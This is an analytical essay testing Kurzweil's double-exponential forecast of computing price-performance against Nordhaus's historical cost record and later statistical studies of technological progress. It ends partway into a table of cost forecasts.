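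The three curved versions differ by a factor of 60 in 1950 and several thousand in 2023. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the machines of the 1940s and 1950s, whose ratings are uncertain.

The fit also creates a problem for the model behind it. In the model's equations, the growth rate of knowledge rises as fast as spending on computing. The fitted formula has that growth rate rising by 1.2 percent a year, so spending should have grown only 3.4-fold over the twentieth century. The appendix puts the world's computing resources at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005. Working back from that at 1.2 percent a year gives $280 billion in 1900, when there was no computer industry.

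The contradiction would disappear if spending had a weaker effect on the growth of knowledge. If spending had grown by 10 percent a year, for example, doubling it would need to speed up that growth by only about 9 percent, compared with 100 percent in Kurzweil's equations. The fitted curve is therefore more compatible with strongly diminishing returns to spending than with the constant returns in the derivation.

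### The milestones

Kurzweil used the formula to predict when computers would match the calculating capacity of human brains. The 2001 essay estimates one brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second: 100 billion neurons, with 1,000 connections each, and 200 calculations per second in each connection. It counts the human race as 10 billion brains. The essay lists four dates:

- one human brain for $1,000 around 2023
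- one human brain for one cent around 2037
- the whole human race for $1,000 around 2049
- the whole human race for one cent around 2059

The formula reproduces all four. They also show the acceleration. A 100,000-fold fall in price, from $1,000 to one cent, takes 14 years for computing power equal to one human brain and only 10 years for computing power equal to the whole human race.

Kurzweil's predicted date for matching one human brain depends less on the acceleration than his later dates do. If the doubling time had stayed at its 2000 value of 1.2 years, $1,000 would have bought a brain's worth of calculation in about 2026 or 2027, only a few years later than he predicted. It would not have bought as much calculation as all human brains combined until the late 2060s, almost two decades later than he predicted. On a straight line through the formula's values for 1900 and 2000, $1,000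 would not have bought even one brain's worth until the late 2040s.

Kurzweil argues that errors in the brain estimate hardly matter, since being wrong by several powers of ten moves the dates by only a few years. This is true on the fitted curve. The 2005 appendix halves the estimate to 10¹⁶ but keeps the date of 2023, because the change saves less than a year. Its estimate for simulating the complicated behavior of every neuron and connection is 10¹⁹, a thousand times higher, which the curve reaches around 2031. But at the century's average doubling time of 2.1 years, a thousandfold increase would take 21 years.

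After 2000, the curve also counts a different kind of calculation. Kurzweil assumed that computers would increasingly perform the simpler calculations found in neural networks, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper than those of an ordinary processor. He equated this saving with about six years of progress. His formula produces the milestones without an added factor of 100, so the assumption changes what the later part of the curve counts without changing its shape. A machine could therefore be on the curve by this measure and still be 100 times below it in conventional calculations. If only conventional calculations counted, the first brain would arrive in about 2029.

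The later milestones run into a physical limit. A commenter under the *LessWrong* post points to Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. The human-race milestone requires at least 10²⁶ calculations per second from $1,000 of hardware. Even if each calculation erased only one bit, the machine would need at least 290 kilowatts at room temperature. The commenter expects practical machines to need more than a hundred times the minimum, or about 40 megawatts. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could avoid the limit but would need more steps and more memory. In 2001, Kurzweil thought the limits of matter and energy would not become an issue until after this century.

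The dates in the 2005 book are not entirely consistent. According to *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay marking the book's twentieth anniversary, Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s. His formula gives about 2 × 10²⁴ for 2045 and does not reach 10²⁶ until 2049, the date in the appendix.

### From a curve to a straight line

Kurzweil was still predicting acceleration in 2009. In the Computer History Museum interview, he forecast a billionfold gain in 25 years, which is larger than the gain of about 140 millionfold that the formula gives for the same period.

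By 2024 he was describing a roughly straight line with a doubling time of about sixteen months, and the introduction to *The Singularity Is Nearer* does not mention a second exponential. Kurzweil was more emphatic in an interview for Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), calling it "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph" and adding that the gain had been the same in exponential terms every year for 81 years. This is constant exponential growth, and it contradicts the claim of 2001. (In the same interview he also said that the cloud gets twice as fast every year for the same money.)

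His explanation has become simpler too. In the 2024 book, he says information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. This statement of the law matches the first three steps of the old derivation, which produce a straight line, but it leaves out the growing resources that made the line bend.

Kurzweil still uses the language of acceleration, writing that in the early 2020s the world entered "the sharply steepening part of the exponential curve". An exponential curve has no such part, because on a linear axis it always looks steepest at the latest date.

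The figures Kurzweil gave in 2024 allow a rough check. According to the book, a dollar buys 1.6 trillion times as much computing as in 1959 and 11,200 times as much as in 2005. In the Science Friday interview, he gave 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar for 1939 and 135 billion for the latest machine. If 2023 is the end point, these figures imply the following average doubling times.

| Period | Kurzweil's 2024 figures | His 2001 formula |
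|---|---|---|
| 1939–1959 | 18 months | 27 months |
| 1959–2005 | 20 months | 18 months |
| 2005–2023 | 16 months | 12 months |

The newer figures show a slight slowdown followed by a modest speedup, whereas under the old formula the doubling time falls by more than half. The book's sixteen-month doubling time matches only the period since 2005. *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a blog review of the book, fits a straight line to the whole chart and gets a longer average of 18.4 months. The reviewer also points out that price-performance was flat from 1978 to 1988 and took another five or six years to catch up.

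The review reports that Kurzweil has also lowered his estimate for the brain to 10¹⁴ calculations per second, a hundredth of the 2005 figure. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, price-performance in 2023 was also about a hundredfold below the old forecast, so the two changes roughly cancel out and the date of the first milestone stays the same. The essay also notes that the new book makes no numerical predictions for future price-performance.

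The straight line also depends on starting in 1939. According to a note on the 2024 chart, Kurzweil chose the period to keep the machines comparable, and the trend goes back at least to the 1880s if rough estimates for electromechanical devices are included. But if both the chart and his earlier data are even roughly right, improvement must have been much slower before 1939 than after it. Extending the line back to 1900 at its average rate would mean that $1,000 of machinery did about one calculation every 160 years, while the 2001 formula gives one every 28 hours.

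## What did Nordhaus find when he rebuilt the record?

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel Prize, rebuilt the record of computing costs from the mid-nineteenth century to 2006. He found that the cost of computing barely fell between 1900 and 1940 and has fallen extremely fast since. This conflicts with Kurzweil's formula, in which price-performance improves about 6,000-fold over those four decades.

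*The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2001) covers 107 devices. A revised draft with the same title (Nordhaus, 2002) covers 187 and lists the speed and cost of each one. The final version, *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007), appeared in the *Journal of Economic History* and covers 253.

### Starting from a clerk

Nordhaus starts his record with a person calculating by hand, whereas Kurzweil's chart starts with a machine. Nordhaus sets that person's speed equal to one, so someone who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80 seconds has one unit of computer power.

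The main evidence for this baseline is a 1909 book by the adding-machine maker Burroughs. A clerk earning eight dollars a week took nine minutes to add a long column of figures by hand, and a minute and a half with a Burroughs machine. Nordhaus also timed some calculations himself.

A human baseline shows how much the early machines improved on what they replaced, which was sometimes not at all. In a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a Japanese abacus champion took an average of 75 seconds to add 50 numbers, while the US Army's best operator in Japan took 120 seconds with an electric calculator. Nordhaus puts the champion at about four and a half times the speed of hand calculation, but abacus users who had just passed the lowest Japanese licensing grade were only about 10 percent faster than people calculating by hand.

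No single test fits both a clerk and a modern computer, so Nordhaus links several measures:

1. For machines up to about 1944, he uses the time taken to add two numbers.
2. A version of Moravec's formula converts speed, memory and word length (the number of bits in each number) into a rating. It assumes seven additions for every multiplication.
3. From the mid-1940s to the early 1970s, he also uses Knight's formula, which adds the time taken to get data in and out and which Knight had calibrated on real workloads.
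4. For later machines, he uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programs that computers run against the clock. The latest set includes chess, face recognition and simulations of the weather.

Nordhaus converted one scale to another using the average ratio between the ratings of machines rated on both. Small errors in these conversions could add up over a trillionfold improvement. To check, his colleague Ray Fair had an ordinary Dell computer do 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions, which took 60 and 315 seconds. From these times alone, Moravec's formula makes the Dell 470 billion times as powerful as a clerk. The linked measures give 410 billion, so the conversions had added very little error.

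Nordhaus replaces the purchase price used in Kurzweil's chart with the estimated hourly cost of using a machine. In the 2007 article, he charges 10 percent of the machine's value a year for interest and another 10 percent for depreciation, and spreads this over 2,000 hours of use. He then adds operating costs, which for the early machines were mainly staff, with no separate entry for electricity.

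### From the clerk to the ENIAC

The 2002 draft gives enough detail to follow two links in the chain. The Burroughs Model 9 of 1905 took 3.3 seconds to add two numbers. It could multiply only by repeated addition, which took about 50 seconds. With seven additions for each multiplication, the average operation took 9.2 seconds. The formula then works as follows:

rating = 0.05 × (6 + log₂ of memory in bits + word length) ÷ average operation time

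The Burroughs worked with numbers of about 30 bits, and Nordhaus counts its memory as one such number. The terms in the bracket are then 6 + 4.9 + 29.9, or about 41, which gives a rating of 0.22. The draft lists the rating as 0.25. The clerk's rating on the same scale is 0.037, so the machine was 6.7 times as fast as the clerk, which fits the company's test.

The machine cost $359, or $5,630 in 1996 money. Spreading a fifth of that over 2,000 hours a year gives 56 cents an hour. Operating costs add $2.66 an hour, presumably the wages of the clerk who pressed the keys. The machine made the clerk almost seven times as fast but raised the cost of an hour's work by half, so each calculation became about four and a half times cheaper.

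The ENIAC's costs were very different. The machine cost $3.3 million in 1996 money, or $330 an hour, while operating it cost only about $15 an hour. The next table compares all three on the same basis. Its last column shows the cost of the amount of work a clerk could do by hand in an hour.

| | Speed (clerk = 1) | Cost per hour of use (1996 dollars) | Cost of a clerk-hour of calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
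| Clerk, 1890 | 1 | $2.17 | $2.17 |
| Burroughs Model 9, 1905 | 6.7 | $3.22 | 48 cents |
| ENIAC, 1946 | 40,000 | $346 | 0.9 cents |

The ENIAC's rating is uncertain. Nordhaus averages the ratings from Moravec's and Knight's formulas, and the published figures imply that Moravec's was more than ten times Knight's. But even on Knight's rating, a calculation on the ENIAC would have cost about one-sixteenth as much as on the Burroughs.

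The relay computers of the same decade saved little or no money over hand calculation. By the same method, the Harvard Mark I of 1944 did a clerk-hour of calculation for about $2.00, only slightly less than a clerk cost. Bell Labs' Model V, finished in 1947, did the same work for about $2.50, which was more than a clerk cost. The large drop in cost came with vacuum tubes.

### Flat, then fast

According to the abstract of the 2007 article, computing improved on hand calculation by between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion times. The article's main table has slightly different figures for 1850 to 2006:

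- Speed rose 2 trillion times.
- The cost of a calculation, adjusted for general inflation, fell by a factor of 7 trillion.
- The cost of a calculation relative to wages fell by a factor of 73 trillion.

The last figure is ten times the one before it because wages rose about ten times as much as prices over those 156 years. The middle figure is closest to the price-performance plotted in Kurzweil's chart.

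Nordhaus then fitted the logarithm of cost with a line whose slope could change in 1945 and every ten years after that. The rates below are logarithmic, so 69 percent a year means that cost halves every year.

| Period | Fall in cost per year | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | 115 years |
| 1945–1955 | 45% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36% | 1.9 years |
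| 1975–1985 | 22% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 1.1 years |

The rate before 1945 is too small to distinguish from zero. Nordhaus found the same in 2001 and 2002, when he had data on fewer machines and placed the first change of slope in 1940. When he estimated the year of the break from the data, the best fit was 1944, though nearby years fit almost as well.

After the war, only the change in 1985 is clearly larger than chance. The estimates also show a slowdown before it, but Nordhaus could not settle its timing or cause, partly because the kind of machine in the data was changing. The median machine of the 1980s was only twice as fast as that of the 1970s, because small personal computers had joined the sample, but its calculations cost less than a twelfth as much.

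Before the war, progress was mostly an increase in the number of machines. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* estimates that the world had produced only about 700 mechanical calculators by 1880, so people still did nearly all calculations by hand. Manufacturers made about 6,700 in the 1890s, 120,000 in the following decade and 780,000 in the decade after that. In the United States, the amount of machine calculation available per hour worked rose about a thousandfold between 1900 and the middle of the century. A price-performance chart does not show this growth, because the number of machines sold does not affect where each model is plotted.

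### How far off could the numbers be?

Nordhaus considers the figures before 1945 the weakest and expects large errors in them. He and his assistant Eric Weese collected data on 32 technologies from before 1940, but he considers both the speed and price data reasonably reliable for only 12. Sources sometimes disagree about an early machine's speed by a factor of three.

The notes to the 2002 draft show how rough some of the prices are:

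- The price of Konrad Zuse's Z1, finished in 1938, is what it cost to rebuild the machine in 1989, because nobody knows the original cost.
- The price of the Z3 leaves out labor, since Zuse built it himself.
- The EDSAC, an early computer at Cambridge University, cost somewhere between £2,500 and $1 million. Nordhaus uses Moravec's figure of $100,000 for lack of anything better.
- The staffing estimate for the British LEO II comes with a warning that it rests on almost no evidence and "should not be used".

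Errors of this size can't produce the break. If a threefold error made progress between 1900 and 1940 look too slow, correcting it would add less than 3 percentage points a year to the growth rate. The rate after the war was about 45 percent a year. The prewar figures would have to be wrong by a factor of millions for the two periods to have similar growth rates.

The later figures have a different weakness, which is that the measured rate of improvement depends on the benchmark. On one set of 30 personal computers from 1998 and 1999, performance per dollar improved by 38 percent in a year on one test and by 24 percent on another, and the publishers of the tests could not explain why. Over the decade to 2002, an office-oriented test showed gains of 52 percent a year, a doubling time of 1.3 years, while Nordhaus's series showed 62 percent, a doubling time of 1.1 years. An acceleration that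 shortened the doubling time by only a few months would therefore be hard to distinguish from a change of benchmark.

The measure also leaves out much of what people want from a computer, such as portability, reliability and a connection to other machines. Nordhaus thinks this probably makes progress look too slow. A benchmark contains only tasks that the computers of its day can handle, and nobody in 1900 could have bought a weather simulation at any price.

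(Readers who check the 2007 article should know that it appears to contain a misprint. It gives the median cost for the 1950s as $76.40, which would make computing more expensive than in the 1940s. The growth rates in the article's next table only work if the figure is 76 cents.)

### Why do official prices fall more slowly?

Nordhaus's prices fall much faster than those in government statistics. The table below shows inflation-adjusted price declines, again as logarithmic rates. The last column converts each rate to the equivalent change over ten years.

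| Source | Period | Fall per year | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| US national accounts, computers and peripherals | 1990–2004 | 18% | 6 times |
| US national accounts, personal computers | 1990–2004 | 29% | 17 times |
| US producer prices, personal computers | 1993–2004 | 31% | 23 times |
| Nordhaus, computer power | 1990–2002 | 58% | 310 times |

Official statisticians use a hedonic index. They estimate how much buyers pay for each feature of a computer, such as memory or disk space, then calculate how the price of a fixed set of features has changed. Nordhaus objects that this measures the price of parts, while users care about how quickly the whole machine works. The index tracks the price of performance only if the price of each part reflects what it adds to performance. The estimates can also be unstable. In a 1995 study that Nordhaus cites, the estimated value of processor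 speed changed more than tenfold from one year to the next.

His other explanation, which he considers more important, is that a computer now does much more than compute. In late 2005, the processor accounted for $218 of the $809 price of a Dell desktop. The rest paid for the disk drive, the case, the software and other things whose prices fall more slowly.

By his own example, though, this explains little of the gap. He supposes that computing made up the whole of a small computer's price in 1965 and a quarter of it in 2005. Leaving out the other parts then raises the annual price decline over those years from 45 to 48 percent. According to the earlier drafts, including printers and similar equipment in the official index accounts for roughly another 3 points. Nordhaus's figure and the broadest official index differ by about 40 points, a discrepancy he called "quite disturbing" in 2002.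 Most of it must therefore come from the difference between pricing parts and timing tasks, or from errors in one of the two approaches.

Nordhaus's measure is more relevant for testing Kurzweil's claim, because the claim is about the price of calculation. The official figures are closer to what a household gets for its money when it buys a new computer.

### How well does Kurzweil's curve fit?

The two records are only partly independent. In 2001, Nordhaus drew heavily on Moravec's data and also used figures from Kurzweil's 1999 book. Neither Moravec nor Kurzweil had explained how he rated the earliest machines, and neither gave a useful answer when Nordhaus asked. Nordhaus and Weese then consulted company histories, technical manuals and trade directories, and found that some of Moravec's figures were inaccurate. Even so, the 2002 draft takes 89 of its 187 ratings directly from Moravec.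 It also uses the US Army history and one of the general histories of computing listed as sources for Kurzweil's chart in *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*.

Nordhaus's estimates and Kurzweil's formula agree well for the period after the war. Nordhaus estimates that the cost of computing fell by 37 percent a year from 1945 to 1980 and by 64 percent a year after that. Kurzweil's formula gives 37 percent for the first period and 53 percent from 1980 to 2006.

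Nordhaus's 2002 data show far less improvement before the war than Kurzweil's formula does. In the data, a punched-card tabulator from 1907 has the best price-performance of the early century. No machine in the table beats it until the Atanasoff–Berry Computer, an experimental vacuum-tube machine of 1942, which was less than three times as good. Kurzweil's formula has price-performance rising about 3,000-fold over the same 35 years.

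Six of Nordhaus's 20 entries from before 1940 come straight from Moravec. Without them, there is still no improvement between the machines of the 1900s and those of the 1930s, so Moravec's ratings don't explain the lack of improvement.

Nordhaus's treatment of wages matters somewhat. The clerk's pay was most of the cost of using an adding machine, and pay was rising faster than prices, so a calculation could stay as expensive even if the machine got cheaper. Kurzweil's chart leaves out operators' pay. On machine cost alone, a Victor adding machine from 1919 had more than four times the price-performance of the best machine of 1907, and more than half that of the ENIAC. The wartime jump is therefore smaller on this measure, but a fourfold gain is still far below 3,000-fold.

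The disagreement seems to come from how low Kurzweil's curve starts. The Burroughs Model 9, on sale in 1905, cost $5,630 in 1996 money and did about 0.05 additions a second for every $1,000. Kurzweil's formula for 1905 gives one calculation every 12 hours, which is about 2,000 times slower, and his curve doesn't reach the level of the Burroughs until 1939. Even if a calculation means a multiplication, the machine's performance per dollar is still about 150 times what the formula gives.

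Moving the early dots up to where Nordhaus puts them would flatten the early part of the line and increase its contrast with the later part, so his record contains more acceleration than Kurzweil's. But the acceleration is concentrated around 1945 and 1985, whereas a double exponential would spread it over every year. In Nordhaus's table, the growth rate is close to zero for decades, jumps to 45 percent, drifts down to 22 percent over the next thirty years and then more than triples.

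### Would cheap computing make the economy explode?

Nordhaus's early drafts ended with forecasts like those in Kurzweil's books. In 2002, when price-performance was improving by about 80 percent a year, Nordhaus calculated that a computer with the capacity of a human brain would cost about $2,000 by 2025 and $1 by 2035. He thought economists should study how such machines would affect society. He dropped these dates from the 2007 article.

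He took up the question himself in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2015). By "singularity" he meant a point after which economic growth speeds up sharply because of advances in computing and artificial intelligence. He extended the cost series and found that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 percent a year from 1940 to 2012. Chips may have improved more slowly in the last decade of that period, but Nordhaus thought parallel computing, cloud computing and better software had made up for this in many uses.

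Nordhaus's central argument is that cheap computing does not by itself produce fast growth, because people also need things that computers can't supply. Its effect on growth depends on how easily information can replace everything else. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which shows how strongly buyers switch to a product when it becomes relatively cheaper. When the elasticity is above 1, buyers switch enough to spend a larger share of their money on the cheaper product, and when it is below 1, they spend a smaller share.

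Suppose that an economy makes only information and handicrafts, and that information becomes a hundred times cheaper. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 1.5, spending on information rises tenfold relative to spending on handicrafts. As information keeps getting cheaper, it takes up nearly all spending, and overall growth approaches the very fast growth of the information sector. If the elasticity is 0.5, relative spending on information falls to a tenth of what it was. Handicrafts eventually take up nearly all spending, and overall growth approaches the slow growth of the handicrafts sector.

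The same reasoning applies to whether computers and other capital can replace workers in production. In his blog post *Failed Singularity Model*, the economist Robin Hanson describes one of Nordhaus's simulations. The number of workers stays constant, capital becomes 10 percent more productive every year, and the elasticity of substitution between labor and information capital is 1.25. Capital slowly takes a larger share of income, and economic growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes.

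Steady exponential progress in computers, which is a straight line on Kurzweil's chart, would therefore be enough to make the economy accelerate if the elasticity were above 1. If it were below 1, even double-exponential progress would not be enough.

Nordhaus devised six tests of whether the United States was approaching a singularity. If it were, productivity growth should be rising, for example, and capital's share of income should be heading toward 100 percent. Productivity growth was slowing. Hanson reports that four of the six predictions failed, with the best estimates pointing in the opposite direction. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, which *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets as not before 2100. The journal version, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021), came out six years after the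 working paper. Nordhaus intended the tests to be rerun as new data came in, so the conclusion could change.

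## Do the data show steady acceleration or a change of rate?

The data rule out a single steady rate for the whole century but do not settle whether improvement sped up gradually or in a few jumps. In the most direct test, *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) examined six long records of progress and rejected constant exponential growth in every one. They could not choose between several kinds of acceleration, and Kurzweil's double exponential came third among the four curves they compared.

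### Five descriptions of the same dots

Three of the candidates are the exponential, double-exponential and hyperbolic curves introduced earlier. The other two consist of straight segments. One has a single structural break, a date when the rate changes from one steady value to a higher one. The other has several breaks, so its doubling time can lengthen as well as shorten.

People who know the record well disagree about which of the five applies. Nordhaus estimated a gain of perhaps tenfold over the whole century before the Second World War, followed by a sharp acceleration, which is a structural break. Gray divided the record into three segments. Jurvetson saw no break, and wrote on steve.blog that the world wars and the Great Depression made no meaningful difference to the long-term path. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) describes Kurzweil's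 series as exponential and, if anything, accelerating, but calls the exact numbers debatable.

Computer engineers often divide the record into periods, each with its own constant growth rate. *Fundamentals of Computer Design*, a textbook chapter, shows microprocessor speed growing 35% a year until the mid-1980s, doubling every 2.3 years, and 58% a year after that, doubling every 1.5 years. By 2001, processors were about 15 times as fast as they would have been at the old rate.

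### How a smooth curve can fit a sudden change

Suppose that price-performance doubles every four years from 1900 to 1950 and every two years from then on, with nothing gradual about the change. Someone who sees only the dots could fit this double exponential to them, where t is the number of years since 1900:

doublings since 1900 = 12.5 × 2^(t/50) − 11.43

| Year | True doublings | Smooth curve | Error of the curve |
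|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0 | 1.1 | 2.1 times too high |
| 1925 | 6.3 | 6.2 | none |
| 1950 | 12.5 | 13.6 | 2.1 times too high |
| 1975 | 25.0 | 23.9 | 2.1 times too low |
| 2000 | 37.5 | 38.6 | 2.1 times too high |
| 2020 | 47.5 | 54.5 | 130 times too high |
| 2050 | 62.5 | 88.6 | 70 million times too high |

Over a hundred years, the curve is never off by much more than a factor of two. Sources for early machines sometimes disagree by a factor of three, so the error would not be visible on a real chart. Even the best single straight line is off by almost a factor of nine in places. Data like these would therefore be enough to reject a straight line, but not to distinguish steady acceleration from a change of rate.

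The smooth curve forecasts too much growth, because its doubling time is 1.4 years in 2000 and keeps getting shorter, while the true doubling time stays at two years. If growth really were accelerating, fitting two straight lines would underestimate it by just as much. Growth after 2000, when Kurzweil had already published a formula, is therefore a better test than any refinement of the fit to earlier machines.

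### Six records of information technology

The data for the 2011 test came from Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 2006 they published a database of how well people could store, move and transform information, with most of the records going back to the nineteenth century. They measured performance on each task both with and without accounting for cost. In *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, Koh and Magee (2008) compared those results with new ones for energy technology. R² in the table is the share of the variation that a straight line on a logarithmic scale explains.

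| Measure | Period | Improvement per year | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information stored per unit of volume | 1880–2004 | 20.8% | 0.92 |
| Information stored per dollar | 1920–2004 | 26.2% | 0.94 |
| Bandwidth of a cable | 1850–2004 | 18.9% | 0.88 |
| Bandwidth, for a given length and cost | 1850–2004 | 19.1% | 0.88 |
| Calculations per second | 1890–2004 | 36.8% | 0.94 |
| Calculations per second per dollar | 1890–2004 | 30.9% | 0.95 |

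The last row is closest to Kurzweil's chart and shows a doubling about every two and a half years. Energy technologies improved by only 3 to 13 percent a year. In both fields, progress in a task continued without a visible jump when one technology replaced another, even when the older technology had stopped improving.

Koh and Magee concluded that progress was continuously exponential. They argue that each improvement builds on all the knowledge accumulated so far, which yields a constant percentage gain. The first three steps of Kurzweil's derivation use much the same reasoning and also produce a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

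An R² of 0.95 is weaker evidence for a constant growth rate than it seems. In the made-up example above, the growth rate doubles halfway through the century, yet a straight line fitted to the whole period on a log scale has an R² of 0.97. Almost any quantity that rises by many powers of ten will give a high R², because the overall rise is much larger than the bend. In the energy study, Koh and Magee tested exponential growth against growth by equal amounts each year. The better exponential fit shows that growth was closer to exponential than to linear, but it doesn't show whether the percentage rate rose.

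In *Progress towards a "more useful theory" of Engineering Innovation*, Magee (2008) also defended the straight line with evidence from other fields, counting more than 40 long-term cases of roughly exponential progress at rates from about 1 to 45 percent a year. Nobody had predicted any of them except Moore's law, so engineers working to a forecast could not have produced the pattern.

In the same lecture, Magee warns about fitting curves to a few early data points. Moore could have fitted an S-curve to the original chip data instead of an exponential. Magee says that curve would have leveled off below 10,000 components per chip, but by 2008 chips had about a billion.

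A later paper, *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), also treats long-run improvement as exponential at a constant yearly rate, with S-curves appearing only in short stretches of the data. It lists Nordhaus's 2007 article among its supporting studies, although the rates in that article range from almost zero before 1945 to 74 percent a year after 1985. A constant rate may describe most technologies well over a few decades and still describe computing poorly over a century.

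### Testing the straight line

At the Santa Fe Institute, Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer, Jessika Trancik and John Paul Gonzales reanalyzed Koh and Magee's six data series. In their 2011 paper, they kept only the points that beat every earlier one, so they didn't have to decide which ordinary machines to include.

They then fitted a family of curves with an adjustable shape, λ:

performance = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

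Here α and β set the starting level and the speed. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes an ordinary exponential. If λ is positive, growth is slower than exponential. If λ is negative, the curve is a hyperbola, and the doubling time shrinks by 0.69 × |λ| years every year. With λ at −0.03, for example, a doubling time of two years would shrink by about a week a year and reach zero after about 96 years.

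The 95 percent confidence interval for λ lay below zero in all six records. Nagy and colleagues therefore rejected a constant rate and found shrinking doubling times for storage, bandwidth and computing. The six results are not fully independent, because each task appears twice, but the three tasks depend on quite different hardware.

The estimated dates at which the hyperbolas become infinite were too uncertain to be useful. A companion piece, *The singularity as a phase transition* (Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales, 2011), argues that such a date should be read as a deadline by which the trend's growth must change character. Its example is the world's population, to which three researchers in 1960 fitted a hyperbola that reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026. They predicted that overcrowding would crush people to death, not that the population would actually become infinite. Falling birth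 rates took population growth off that curve long before that date.

They also criticized Kurzweil for dismissing hyperbolic growth on the grounds that infinite knowledge is hard to imagine. They argued that a hyperbola can describe past growth well even if growth does not continue to infinity.

### Which kind of acceleration?

The 2011 paper then compared the hyperbola with a single exponential, two joined exponentials and Kurzweil's double exponential. Jurvetson had warned the researchers that "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments", so they used the statistical procedure to choose the date of the break between the two joined exponentials.

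A curve with more adjustable numbers will usually fit better, even when the extra flexibility captures only noise. To allow for this, they used the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, where lower is better:

BIC = number of parameters × log(number of data points) − 2 × log(likelihood)

The likelihood measures how probable the data would be if the curve were right. With 20 data points, each extra parameter adds a penalty of 3 to the score, so it improves the score only if it makes the data more than about 4.5 times as probable. The single exponential had four parameters, the hyperbola and the double exponential had five each, and the two joined exponentials had six.

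The two joined exponentials scored better than the hyperbola on five of the six records, all except plain bandwidth. The double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola on four of the six. Nagy and colleagues considered these differences much too small to rank the curves, and did not rule out that the double exponential might forecast best.

They also did not endorse the winning model, two joined exponentials. Unlike Nordhaus, they did not interpret the break dates as technological revolutions, and they expected the model to predict badly because a trend that has changed once can change again. That is a reasonable objection to using the model for forecasting, but it is little reason to reject it as a description of the past, when a single large change, such as the arrival of electronic switching, may have occurred.

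An appendix to the paper offers a theory, but it doesn't settle the question either. The theory assumes that an invention is complete only when the last of its many requirements is in place. Growth can then be slower than exponential, exactly exponential or hyperbolic, depending on how the completion times are distributed, so data are still needed to determine which occurred.

The rejection of a constant rate supports Kurzweil's claim that doubling times have become shorter, but it doesn't establish that growth is double-exponential, because other curves fit about equally well.

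### The weight of the early dots

Much of the evidence for a bend in the curve comes from the years with the fewest machines. Plotting only record-setting machines leaves even fewer points, because periods without improvement have none. With Nordhaus's 2002 data, such a chart would have a 35-year gap before 1942.

An error in the starting value can greatly change the doubling rate. Kurzweil's formula has price-performance doubling about 17 times between 1900 and 1950, or once every three years. If the starting value were 2,000 times higher, to match the Burroughs adding machine, and the 1950 value stayed the same, price-performance would have doubled only about six times, or once every eight or nine years.

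Errors can also persist from one machine to the next. For example, a wrong conversion between two measures of speed will skew the rating of every machine it is used for in the same direction. Koh and Magee assumed that each error was independent when they fitted straight lines to the data. Nagy and colleagues found that this assumption failed, and used a model in which machines closer together in time have more similar errors.

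Correlation between errors considerably reduces the amount of evidence. If it fades with a characteristic time of ten years, errors one year apart have a correlation of 0.90, and errors ten years apart 0.37. A century of closely spaced data points would then give about as much information on the average level as five or six independent ones. A test that ignored this would greatly understate the uncertainty and show bends where there were only runs of related errors.

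Dropping everything before 1945 avoids the weakest data but also removes most of the bend. Over the whole twentieth century, the best straight line misses Kurzweil's curve, as given by the formula in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, by up to a factor of 12. Between 1945 and 2000, the best line misses it by no more than a factor of 2.6, although the curve's doubling time still falls by almost half. Even if the formula were exactly right, the postwar machines alone might appear to lie on a straight line. In the made-up example with a break in 1950, dropping the first half of the century would leave a perfectly straight line.

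A roughly straight postwar chart is therefore compatible with both steady acceleration and a change of rate, as is Kurzweil's 2024 chart, which starts in 1939. Only data on prewar machines, whose speeds and prices are uncertain, can distinguish the two.

### How wide should a forecast be?

Costs can stray from a trend even when its underlying rate is constant. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) models the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock.

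This differs from drawing a line through the dots in how it treats a bad year. On the trend-line view, the next dot is expected to return to the line. In a random walk the setback is permanent, and progress continues from the new level. The expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is roughly:

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of a yearly shock, and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The τ term comes from accumulated shocks. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated drift, and it grows faster. The two terms are equal when the forecast extends as far ahead as the data go back.

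The estimate of the drift uses only the first and last costs, because the ones in between cancel out. Over a century of computing, the estimated average rate would therefore depend entirely on one very old machine and one new one.

To test the model, Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs were clearly falling. Most were chemicals, and the rest included solar panels, memory chips, milk and beer. From each of many past dates, they estimated the drift using the previous five yearly changes and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. They then compared more than 6,000 forecasts with the actual costs. The errors grew with the length of the forecast as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size until the researchers allowed part of each shock to carry over into the following year.

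Their corrected formula and their estimates for three kinds of computer hardware give the following forecasts for 20 years ahead. Each range should contain the outcome about 95 percent of the time.

| Technology | Time for cost to halve | Central forecast of the fall in cost | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
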